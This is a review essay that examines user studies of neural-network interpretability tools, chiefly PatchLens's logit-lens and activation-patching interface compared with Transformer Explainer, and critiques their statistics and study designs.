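PatchLens lets people with no training in machine learning look inside a large language model. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop with 13 students before the tool was designed, a pilot with ten students, and a randomised comparison in which 32 learners used PatchLens and 29 used an established tool. Each stage used new participants, so nobody in the final comparison had practised with an earlier version. The comparison found a large difference in what people chose to do, but it did not settle which tool taught them more.

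### Reading a model's states as words

In a language model, the list of numbers that represents a token after a particular layer is that token's state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix, W, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A softmax step then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies these final steps early (both formulas leave out a routine rescaling):

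final prediction = softmax(W × state after the last layer)

logit lens at layer 20 = softmax(W × state after layer 20)

The second line gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer 20. Lincroft and colleagues show this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large open model, and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the lens turns the state for "Tower" into a ranking with "France" first and "Paris" third. PatchLens displays these readings in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and clicking a cell opens its full ranking.

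The readings are approximate. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highly at layer 20, and the model may rely on information that does not correspond to any highly ranked word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens is more faithful, but it must be fitted to each model separately. Lincroft and colleagues kept the logit lens so that PatchLens would work with any model on the remote service it uses.

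### Moving a state from Paris to Rome

The logit lens shows what a state resembles but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by moving a state from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its states. It predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 replace the state for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved state for "Tower". The later layers continue from the replaced state.
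4. Check the prediction, which is now "Paris".

In PatchLens, the user does this by dragging a cell from one grid onto the other.

This result shows that the moved state was sufficient to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a sufficient state need not be necessary. Suppose a model holds the city in two places and can answer from either. Moving one copy into another run may change the answer there, but damaging that copy in the original run would not change the answer, because the model could still use the other.

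A patch can also trace only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so the experiment cannot find the parts of the model that handle English or recognise a question about a city. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of method also affects the results. Researchers therefore repeat a patch across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. A PatchLens user makes one patch at a time and can draw a conclusion only about that place and that pair.

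### Thirteen philosophy students and a heatmap

Lincroft and colleagues began with a formative study of thirteen philosophy graduate students at a summer school, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. The students worked through a notebook tutorial on the logit lens and then explored a question of their own.

Nine of the ten students who finished the exploration found something potentially interesting. One, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not tell what this implied about the model in general, which is reasonable after one prompt.

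The notebook displayed the results as a conventional heatmap, and ten of the thirteen students said they were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps. They struggled to connect the coloured squares with the states inside the model. They were also confused that the model predicts after every token of the prompt, not only at the end.

Designing an experiment was harder than thinking of a question. The logit lens works best when the next token is a single predictable word, which rules out most ordinary sentences. One student had to rewrite a rhyming prompt before it showed the intended contrast, and another generated more variants than they could read. Several said they wanted to change the model's internals as well as observe them.

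To address these problems, PatchLens prints words in the grid, includes patching, and supplies tutorials whose prompts the author has already checked. The workshop could not show that these were the best solutions, but a formative study is not meant to show that.

### What the ten pilot students changed

Ten students from a later year of the summer school used the first full version for two hours, after a short introduction by an instructor. Nine completed the SUS. Their scores ranged from 32.5 to 75 and averaged 51.9, well below the usual benchmark of 68. With that much spread, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be roughly 41 to 63, so similar students would probably also have found the tool hard to use.

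Lincroft and colleagues write that a score from so few people locates problems rather than measuring usability. This seems the wrong way round, since it was the students' written answers that located the problems:

| What the students reported | What the team did |
|---|---|
| They could not find their way around without outside help | Added a walkthrough that introduces each control |
| The control for skipping layers was unclear | Added a short explanation beside it |
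| An orange marking on the predicted token was unclear | Removed it |
| They had forgotten how the two techniques differ | Expanded the tutorial and linked explanations from each view |
| A space at the end of a prompt produced misleading results | Made the tool clean up spaces automatically |
| The screen was crowded | Highlighted the final prediction but kept the dense grid |
| They wanted to patch several places at once | Declined, to keep the idea simple |

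A small pilot can find problems like the space bug, which made two students lose confidence in the tool. One student would have been enough to justify fixing it. The crowding complaint came back in the final study, where six of the 32 PatchLens users criticised the layout.

Few papers describe their early stages this fully. *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"* (Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos, 2026) analysed 904 CHI conference papers published between 2008 and 2025 that mention a pilot study. About 37% described the pilot and the main study in separate sections. Only 22% gave detailed results from the pilot, 72% gave a summary or a brief mention, and 6% gave no results. Many did not state what the researchers had changed because of the pilot.

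These percentages are rough, because a language model labelled the papers. A person checked its labels for where 56 of the papers reported their pilots, and only 33 were right. The label for pilots with their own main section was the least accurate, so the true share with a separate section may well be below 37%. Ticona and colleagues report no similar check on the labels for level of detail.

They also found that researchers use "pilot" loosely. The PatchLens pilot tested the tool, but Lincroft and colleagues do not mention rehearsing the final study or its knowledge test. A rehearsal might have caught a faulty question that they noticed only after the study.

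### Transformer Explainer as the baseline

For the final comparison, Lincroft and colleagues chose a strong baseline, Transformer Explainer. It runs GPT-2, a small, older language model, in the user's browser and draws the flow of data through the model's parts. Users can type their own text and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how predictable the next word is. They can also follow a guided tour, which the tool's developers added after an early assessment. In that assessment, 74% of 145 people preferred the tool to a blog post, but some did not know what to look at first.

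The developers then tested the finished tool against a blog post and a video. The version of *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented at CHI in 2026 reports results from 90 people divided equally among the three. The tool's users answered 73% of seven questions correctly on average, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored no better than the blog readers.

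This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks. Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of 128 participants, some for failing to answer simple questions about the resource they had studied. Those questions differed between the groups, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each. They also used one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double the p-value for the quiz from 0.021 to 0.042, which is still just significant, but would raise those for the overall experience ratings to 0.052 and 0.066.

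### Neither a difference nor equivalence

Lincroft and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted people who had no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in how it works. Most already used generative AI several times a week. Each participant used only one of the two tools (a between-subjects design), so that nobody could carry over knowledge from one to the other.

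After using their tool, participants filled in several questionnaires and answered 13 multiple-choice questions. One asked what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" of a false statement. (The number is generated text like the rest of the sentence.) PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95% confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34).

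The interval includes zero, so the study does not establish that Transformer Explainer taught people more. If the tools were equally good, about one in eight studies of this size would still produce a gap at least this large.

The study does not show that the tools are equally good either, because the data would also fit a true advantage of two and a half questions for Transformer Explainer, nearly a fifth of the test. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, researchers still routinely describe such results as showing no difference, despite repeated warnings.

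Showing that two tools are about equally good requires a different test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends first choosing the smallest difference that would matter, then using two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen limits. If a difference of one question matters, the limits are −1 and 1, and the 90% interval here, about −2.5 to 0.1, extends far below the lower one. Even if the tools were equally good, a study would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than one question.

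The minimum detectable effect was 2.20 questions, so the study could easily miss a smaller gap that still mattered. The observed gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the typical medium effect in Ortloff and colleagues' review of CHI papers. Detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 100 people per group.

Lincroft and colleagues also point out that the gap is smaller than the test's standard error of measurement, 1.53 questions. This is less relevant than it sounds, because 1.53 is the typical error in one person's score. Much of that error cancels out in a group average, and the confidence interval already accounts for the rest.

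The result still rules out, at the usual level of confidence, a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question on this test. Anyone choosing a tool to teach these particular facts would have a slight reason to prefer Transformer Explainer.

### A biased question and six missing people

Lincroft and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Analysis | Difference in questions | 95% interval |
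|---|---|---|
| Main result | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without question K7 | −0.91 | −2.36 to 0.54 |
| Without the easiest question | −1.13 | −2.65 to 0.39 |
| Adjusted for earlier differences between the groups | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
| With six excluded people put back | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

K7 accounts for a quarter of the gap. It asks what changes inside a model when a prompt includes three film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The right answer is that the model uses the examples as input and its weights stay the same. Three of the four options mention weights, a term used in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. A PatchLens user might therefore have understood the idea without recognising the answer.

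Lincroft and colleagues were right to keep K7 in their main result. They noticed the problem only after the study, and dropping a question that hurt their own tool would have looked like choosing the result. They also wrote the test alongside the PatchLens tutorial, so other questions may have favoured PatchLens in less obvious ways.

The exclusions made a bigger difference, more than doubling the gap. Of the 67 people who finished, Lincroft and colleagues removed four who had changed their answers about their AI background until they passed the screening survey, one who had received both assignments, and one who had completed the final survey in under five minutes. Four of these six were in the PatchLens group. Based on the published averages, those four must have scored a mean of at least 8.5, and probably more than 10, compared with 7.44 for the people who remained. It makes sense that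 people who had hidden their AI experience would do well, and removing them was reasonable because the study was about beginners.

The groups also differed before they started. People assigned to Transformer Explainer were 0.67 standard deviations more interested in learning about AI, while PatchLens users had seen more media coverage of AI and used it somewhat more often. *Testing for baseline differences in randomized controlled trials* cites long-standing guidance against testing whether baseline differences, meaning those present at the start of a study, are significant. If researchers have assigned people at random, any initial differences are due to chance, unless dropouts or exclusions have changed the groups since. It is more useful to check whether adjusting for the differences changes the result, and here it hardly did.

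Two gaps in the design matter more than these adjustments. Lincroft and colleagues gave the test only once, after people had used the tools, and no group went without a tool, so the scores cannot show how much either tool taught anyone. Scores do not always improve. They cite an experiment by Zhao and others in which scores on questions about language models fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial.

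None of the 13 questions asked people to read a logit lens or interpret a patch. That was fair to Transformer Explainer's users, who had seen neither, but it left out what PatchLens is designed to teach. A further test for PatchLens users could have shown them two grids and asked two questions with known answers: which patch would turn "Rome" into "Paris", and whether a successful patch would prove that the model stores the city only in that place.

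### Lower scores with slightly more confidence

After the test, participants rated how well they could explain each of its nine topics. PatchLens users rated themselves higher than Transformer Explainer users, averaging 3.45 out of 5 against 3.30, but answered fewer of the test questions correctly (57% against 67%). The difference in ratings was also inconclusive, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.65, but researchers who had collected only ratings might have reported a small lead for PatchLens.

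Lincroft and colleagues also converted both measures to a scale from 0 to 100%, on which PatchLens users rated themselves above their actual accuracy on six of the nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on one. The researchers suggest this resembles the overconfidence of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study. It might, but the conversion arbitrarily treats a rating of 3 as 50% accuracy. Much of the contrast between the tools also comes from the same uncertain gap in test scores. Fifteen of the 61 people gave all nine topics the same rating, so they may not have thought about each one separately.

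In both groups, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score better, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52.

### Twenty-one people wrote their own prompts

The clearest behavioural result is that 21 of the 32 people who used PatchLens wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. The exact 95% intervals are about 47% to 81% and 0.1% to 18%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The researchers took these figures from logs, so politeness could not affect them the way it affects ratings.

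Part of the difference in overall activity comes from how the tools start. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nine people never ran a prompt. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs one. The starting state cannot explain why people wrote new prompts, though, because the PatchLens tutorial supplied eighteen they could have used.

The tutorials probably explain much more. Each unit of a PatchLens tutorial suggests that learners try a prompt of their own, and the tutorial in this study had nine units. Transformer Explainer's tour also invites people to change the text, but it mainly leads them through the parts of the model. Its users ran 27 prompts, and 26 of those just added words to the sentence on the screen.

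The prompts PatchLens users wrote also followed their tutorial closely. One unit used an unfinished prompt in which the user mentions having already named a favourite colour, but does not repeat it. The unit's lesson was that a model can draw only on the text in front of it, not on earlier conversations. Three people wrote their own versions, including one about a favourite pet. Twelve wrote factual sentences like the tutorial's landmark examples, and fourteen wrote arithmetic patterns after a unit on them. One person carried a pattern of false statements over into language, writing "Cats are made up of small mice."

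Lincroft and colleagues conclude that exploration depends less on what a tool allows than on the kinds of question it teaches people to ask. Their evidence fits this, but people may also have written prompts simply because they were following the tutorial's instructions. The two tools differed in their instructions, examples, display and underlying model. Removing the suggestions for half of the PatchLens users, or adding nine similar ones to Transformer Explainer, would show how much of the gap the suggestions caused.

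In Cho and colleagues' study of Transformer Explainer, users rated typing their own text among the most useful features, and many praised it in their comments. Cho and colleagues do not report how often people used the feature, so the praise may have come from people who tried it once or twice.

Writing a prompt also doesn't show that someone learned from it. Lincroft and colleagues do not report whether people who wrote more prompts scored higher, or how many completed a patch without help. One participant spent a long time dragging and dropping and said, "I don't think I got it to work".

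### Less mental effort, for possibly less material

PatchLens users also reported less mental demand, with a median of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer. To measure the difference, Lincroft and colleagues used Cliff's delta, which compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

δ = share of pairs in which the PatchLens user gave the higher rating − share in which the PatchLens user gave the lower rating

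A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to give higher ratings. Here it was −0.38 (95% interval −0.61 to −0.12, p = 0.009). This was one of four measures of experience, but the result would still be significant after correcting for four comparisons. The other three (usability, engagement and how easy the explanations were to follow) favoured PatchLens, but not conclusively. PatchLens's average SUS score was 59.1, which is below 68 but higher than in the pilot, though the pilot involved different people and an instructor.

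Lower demand is welcome if people learn as much. People may have found PatchLens less demanding because its design was better or because it gave them less to learn. It introduces almost no technical vocabulary apart from "token" and "next-token prediction", while Transformer Explainer also covers embeddings, attention heads and sampling settings. The test scores were too inconclusive to distinguish between these explanations.

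### Two coders who often disagreed

Participants also described in writing what had helped, what had confused them and what they would improve. Two of the paper's authors coded all 183 responses separately, using 21 codes for their content, such as "jargon" or "difficulty with navigation", and two for empty answers. A response could have several codes, so the coders might agree only partly. Krippendorff's alpha can take this into account:

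α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Lincroft and colleagues measured disagreement with MASI, which gives partial credit when two coders' sets of codes overlap. If one coder chooses "jargon" and the other chooses both "jargon" and "confusion", the disagreement counts as two-thirds of a point instead of a full point.

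Alpha was 0.47, so the coders disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. Grouping similar codes raised it to 0.58, still below the 0.67 that researchers often require even for tentative conclusions. The coders had already discussed about a fifth of the responses, which may have inflated their agreement.

They then discussed every difference until they agreed, which changed or settled the codes for 107 responses. Agreement reached this way doesn't show that two other people would have chosen the same codes. Lincroft and colleagues therefore report how often each code occurred but draw no statistical conclusions from the counts. They treat differences between the groups as differences in what people chose to write about, not as measurements of what they experienced.

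This caution affects one of the paper's more interesting findings, that 13 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with three of the 32 PatchLens users. Trouble with navigation was more common among PatchLens users, with eleven mentioning it compared with three Transformer Explainer users. Lincroft and colleagues write that the confidence intervals overlap for every code, but with the usual methods they do not quite overlap for jargon. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.003 for that difference, though correcting for 21 codes would raise it to about 0.06. The coders also agreed better on jargon than on most codes (kappa 0.65), so this contrast is more credible than the others.

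The weakest finding is that six PatchLens users, but only one Transformer Explainer user, described an early struggle that eased with practice. Agreement on this code was no better than chance (kappa = 0.00). Kappa is unreliable for rare codes, but there is still little reason to trust this difference between the tools.

Lincroft and colleagues are less careful in the paper's discussion, where they state in a heading that showing people a model's internals shifts the difficulty from the material to the interface. The most common complaint about PatchLens, made by twelve of its 32 users, was that they did not understand what the rows, layers, cells or values in the grid meant. The researchers count this as a problem with the interface, but somebody who does not know what a layer is may be struggling with the material.

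## How the design choices compare across the studies

The six main studies compare as follows. The last column gives the strongest claim that each one supports.

| Study | Participants | Task | Known answer? | Baseline | Time | Main measure | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralVis, Zhang and colleagues | 10 software engineering students | Describe networks and mark critical features | Only for the easy parts | None | 1 hour for four tasks | Tasks finished | People can operate the tool |
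| ConceptViz, Li and colleagues | 12 computer science students who knew the method | Find features that represent a concept | No | None | 20 minutes per search | Ratings and interviews | Similar students would rate it highly |
| Umlaut, Schoop and colleagues | 15 non-experts, nearly all graduate students | Find and fix planted bugs | Yes | Same editor without the tool | 15 minutes per program | Bugs found and fixed | It helps people find bugs that it checks for |
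| Feature visualisation, Borowski and colleagues | 10 people who knew convolutional networks | Predict which photograph excites a unit | Yes | Photographs, or no images | No limit | Share of right answers | Photographs help more on this task |
| Interpretability tools, Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists observed, 197 people surveyed | Examine a model built on faulty data | Yes, for the faults | No group without charts | Survey averaged 44 minutes | Faults noticed, charts explained | Practitioners can miss faults and still feel confident |
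| PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues | 61 people with no formal AI background | Learn from one tool, then take a test | Yes, for the test | Transformer Explainer | About 1 hour in all | Test score, prompts written | Its users write more prompts of their own |

### Why the task matters most

The choice of task affects the conclusions more than any other design choice in the table. Borowski and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each ran their main test with ten people, but only Borowski and colleagues asked questions that people could get wrong and scored the answers. Their results could therefore have contradicted their expectations, whereas almost any answer from the students who tried Zhang and colleagues' tool, NeuralVis, would have counted as a success.

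Having a known answer to check against can also teach researchers more than adding participants or comparing more tools. Sharma and Rawassizadeh had 31 participants and seven tools but set no tasks, so they learned less about what people can do than Kaur and colleagues, who had eleven participants and a list of known faults.

A study needs a fair baseline because a good score might have nothing to do with the tool. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024) describes a test similar to Umlaut's, in which 15 specialists looked for planted faults in a program that learns to balance a pole by trial and error. Participants first worked for 15 minutes without the tool, and the researchers then counted the new faults they found with it. Participants might have found some of those faults anyway with more time and practice. Schoop and colleagues avoided this problem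 by varying which condition came first.

The contents of a test can also favour one side. The planted bugs favoured Umlaut, while the PatchLens test left out the skills that only PatchLens teaches. Studies would be more informative if they included some questions that suit each tool and some that suit neither, and reported the results for each group separately.

Time limits matter less, as long as some participants fail to complete the tasks within them. This happened in Umlaut's baseline condition but not in the NeuralVis study.

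The choice of participants determines whom a result applies to. All 31 NeuroViz participants had already studied neural networks in their courses, so the study could not show whether its animations make sense to beginners. Lincroft and colleagues designed PatchLens with one population and tested it on another. They list this as a limitation, but it also rules out the suspicion that they tuned the tool to the people who tested it.

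Interviews are most useful when the researchers already know whether the participant was right. When a participant missed a fault, Kaur and colleagues could learn why from what that person had said while looking at it. Li and colleagues do not report scores for their students' choices, so readers cannot tell which of the students' compliments were well founded.

### How typical these studies are

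Few researchers in this field measure how well their participants perform. In the survey by Subramonyam and Hullman, all 52 papers relied on case studies, which describe somebody using the tool to learn something about a model. The researchers also gathered users' opinions in 34 papers (65.4%) and measured users' performance in eight (15.4%). Four of the six studies in the table measured performance, so they are more rigorous than most.

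ConceptViz's second worked example is a typical case study. An expert searching for superheroes found a feature that responded to franchises such as Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the monkey king of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that the feature was specific to characters from entertainment franchises. This was a reasonable guess from a handful of names, but a list of 200 names chosen in advance would have tested it properly.

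The survey also examined what happened after an insight. In 27 of the 52 papers, an expert user (15 papers) or one of the researchers (12 papers) changed a model, its data or its training as a result. Another 15 papers only described changes that a user could make or might make later. Only 19 papers described or quantified the effect of an action on the model or the process of building it, although most of these tools are supposed to improve models.

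These percentages depend on how Subramonyam and Hullman chose the papers. They started with 259 from an earlier survey covering 2010 to 2020 and added 155 from a keyword search covering 2020 to 2022. They kept a paper only if it presented an interactive visualisation, explained how people could use it to change a model, stated design goals and included some kind of evaluation. This left 76 papers. They sampled 52 of these and spent two to three hours on each. They do not explain how they drew the sample, and they say it is not meant to be comprehensive. Since they excluded papers with no evaluation, the share of all such papers that measure performance may be lower than 15%.

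A newer count suggests user studies are rare in machine learning research more generally. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explaining AI models from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. This doesn't mean user studies have become rarer since the earlier survey, which used a very different sample. Many of the 617 papers present a mathematical technique with no interface to test, and the count excluded human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

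The 11% is also a rough figure. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, more than 12,000 in all. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. That is an error rate of around 12%, which is as large as the share being measured. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 6%. If it had missed half of the real user studies and reported no false ones, the true share would be 22%.

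Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only four had run a user study to evaluate their explanations, while 15 had compared them with expert knowledge. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three-quarters found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that Kaur and colleagues had found that people who misread their charts could still be enthusiastic.

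### Tools fitted to a few experts and familiar data

Subramonyam and Hullman mainly criticise researchers for drawing general conclusions from a very narrow base, which they compare to a model overfitting its training examples. A team asks a few experts what they need, builds a tool that suits them, and then asks the same experts whether the tool is useful. In three of the surveyed papers, the authors were the experts.

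Familiar data make this worse, because a team that already knows which digits a network tends to confuse can keep adjusting its tool until the confusion is visible, then present the picture as a discovery. Nine of the surveyed papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 and six used MNIST, all standard image collections that researchers have studied for years. The NeuralVis and Umlaut studies used these collections too. One team in the survey said that MNIST was too simple to teach them much about diagnosing a model.

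The criticism seems fair, but it creates a problem for known-answer tasks, since researchers who plant a fault know about it too. They can deal with this by finishing the tool first and then having a colleague outside the team choose the faults. The test would then show whether the tool helps with problems its designers did not have in mind.

Readers also rarely learn how hard it was to find a successful example. A team might discover something interesting in its first ten minutes with a tool or only after three weeks, and the finished case study could look the same. Subramonyam and Hullman found one paper whose authors said they had explored many analyses before choosing which to present.

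### The case for small studies

Experts are scarce, which is a good reason for testing with few of them. The surveyed teams that did consult people before designing a tool spoke to between two and 20 people. Five experts may reveal more about a specialised tool than 50 volunteers who have to learn the vocabulary first.

For a tool with a very small audience, ten people may even be most of the population. Suppose that a company has twelve engineers who would ever use a certain viewer, and ten of them test it. Statisticians then multiply the usual standard error by a correction, where N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample:

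√((N − n) / (N − 1)) = √(2 / 11) ≈ 0.43

The uncertainty from not testing everyone is less than half of what the standard formula gives, so the company can learn a good deal about its own engineers. The correction does not apply to conclusions about engineers elsewhere, and it does not remove the chance variation in how each person performed on the day.

Greenberg and Buxton (2008), in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, warned that testing a design too early can lead people to abandon a good idea. New inventions tend to be awkward at first, and people tend to prefer what they already know. If a team compares a rough prototype with a polished rival, the prototype will probably do worse, even if the idea behind it is better. PatchLens may be an example. The students in its pilot gave it a low usability score, and a team that treated the score as final might have given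 up.

Some researchers also argue that it is faster to build many methods and see which ones practitioners find useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss this objection to their position. They accept that quick experiments can produce useful insights, and they do not want work on new methods to stop. But they reject the comparison with the early years of deep learning, when methods also developed faster than theory. Researchers then could see that predictions were getting more accurate. In the view of Moshkovitz and colleagues, research on explanations has no comparable sign of progress.

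Defenders and critics agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Subramonyam and Hullman write that small case studies are reasonable for exploratory work, and that it may be too early to expect results in this field to generalise. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend interviews as well as controlled experiments. Greenberg and Buxton warned that a usability test can make an academic prototype look more scientifically worthy than it is. Both sides would let Zhang and colleagues publish NeuralVis with a ten-student study, but would have reason to object to the paper's use of the word "proves".

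They differ more over what should happen next. The argument for protecting new ideas is persuasive for any single prototype but less so for a whole field over more than a decade, because if every team presents an early design and then moves on to another, nobody finds out which designs work.

### What a short session misses

*ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) is one of two studies that came closer to real work than most of those in the table. It describes a tool that shows how strongly a network's neurons respond to chosen examples or groups of examples, and the tool is one of the 52 in Subramonyam and Hullman's survey. Kahng and colleagues spent a year developing it with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, which then made it available on its internal machine learning platform.

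The long collaboration revealed needs that a one-hour test on MNIST would probably have missed. Many of the engineers kept their own collections of test cases, such as the sentence "Let's take a cab", which a good model should classify as a request for transport. Kahng and colleagues therefore let users add their own examples and define their own groups. The researchers also found faults in the first two versions without running an experiment. The first could display only one example at a time, so users could not compare examples. The second drew a separate block for every operation in the network, which became overwhelming in models with close to a hundred operations.

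The ActiVis evaluation consisted of one 60-minute session with each of three employees. They spent the first 20 minutes answering questions about their usual work, then learned to use the tool and tried it on their own models and data while thinking aloud. One of them, a data scientist whom the paper calls Carol, noticed that some neurons never responded to anything and decided to change the training settings. It is rare in this literature for a participant to act on a real model in this way, but Kahng and colleagues do not report whether her model improved.

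They do describe an improvement in another example, in which a scientist called Alice finds inactive neurons, trains new models with different settings and gets better results from some of them. However, they present Alice's story as a usage scenario based on discussions with staff, not an observed session. They also give no figures for how many employees used the tool or how often, and had only planned a longer study of its effects on Facebook's work.

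In *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) used realistic tasks but not the participants' own models. Their tool lets developers compare versions of a network and then look inside each one, down to single neurons. They based the tasks on interviews with developers. One task was to choose an image classifier for a small device, where accuracy, speed and file size all matter. Four people with experience of deep learning, two of whom had helped define the tool's requirements, worked through the tasks in sessions of about two hours. The researchers had trained all the networks beforehand on MNIST.

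All four participants completed the two main tasks, in 22 to 40 minutes. The least experienced was the fastest, so a study that measured only speed would have ranked him first. He reached the same conclusions as the others, but his analysis was shallower.

A third, optional task shows why researchers should watch other people use a tool in addition to writing their own examples. In the paper's worked example, a developer finds a misplaced function in an image-generating network and removes it, and retraining "proves the refinement's success". Participants compared the faulty network with the repaired one and found the difference in structure, but they did not see a major improvement. Spinner and colleagues suggest that the images from both networks may have been too blurry.

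Participants rated iNNspector as better than their usual way of working, but they made the comparison from memory. When asked how much time it would save, one said he would "have to use it a bit more". Another said it depended on how long the models took to set up, which the researchers had already done for him. Setup can also take a lot of storage, about 70 gigabytes for the 18 small networks prepared for the tasks. Developers with large models would notice this in the first week, but participants would not notice it in a two-hour session.

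Short sessions are a similar weakness in studies of learners. Lincroft and colleagues tested people immediately after they used PatchLens, so the study did not measure what they remembered a month later or whether they used chatbots differently. The earlier experiments that Lincroft and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, a short lesson on how a model works did not make people less likely to accept its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of its correct ones. In another, a two-hour workshop made people better at judging a model's answers.

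### A plan for a team with ten people

A team that can recruit only ten people should settle on one main question before it designs the study:

| Question | Design | What the team could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where do people get stuck? | Two rounds of five people with set tasks, and a redesign in between | It found and fixed these faults |
| Do people read the display correctly? | Ten people answer many short questions with known answers | People like these usually do, or usually do not |
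| Does the tool beat the usual method? | Each person uses both, on different problems and in a balanced order | The tool helped on these problems, if the benefit is large |
| Could it improve real models? | Three or four people use it on their own models for several weeks | It led to these changes, with these effects |
| Will people keep using it? | Ten people keep access after the study, and the team logs their use | This many were still using it after two months |

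Ten people are too few to show that two tools are equally good, or to estimate what share of engineers would benefit. A team that needs either answer should recruit more participants or ask a different question.

The comparison with the usual method is the hardest of these designs to get right. For a tool that helps engineers find faults in image classifiers, the team could rehearse with two of its ten people and study the other eight, assigning two to each of the four possible sequences of tools and problem sets. Each engineer examines six networks with the new tool and six with their usual tools, spending five minutes on each network. In each set of six, four networks have a planted fault and two have none, so the team can count false alarms as well as faults found.

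After the tool is finished, a colleague outside the team chooses the faults, including some the tool was not built to reveal. Another person who did not help build the tool then interviews each engineer about one network they got right and one they got wrong. Using two participants for the rehearsal raises the smallest difference the study can reliably detect from about 1.0 to about 1.2 standard deviations. This is a reasonable loss because the rehearsal can reveal an impossible task before it spoils the results.

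Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that researchers report seven things, most of which would fit in a short paper:

1. every dataset used in the examples and the evaluation
2. limits on the size of model or data that the tool can handle
3. how long people need to learn the tool
4. what confused people and where they failed
5. how the model performed before and after any change that the tool inspired
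6. the settings used to process the data, and how the researchers chose them
7. how much time and effort the researchers spent finding their examples

A team with ten participants should also say how it recruited them, whether any had helped with the design, and what help they received during the session. It should publish the exact wording of the tasks and the rules for marking them. With so few people, it can print everyone's scores in a table, so readers can see whether most people improved or one person accounted for all of the average improvement.

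The team might report its main result like this, with invented numbers: "Eight engineers from our company, none of whom had worked on the tool, found 23 of 32 planted faults with it and 14 of 32 with their usual tools. They reported faults in 3 of 16 sound networks with the tool and 2 of 16 without it." The team could then add how many of the 23 faults were of a kind the tool was built to reveal.
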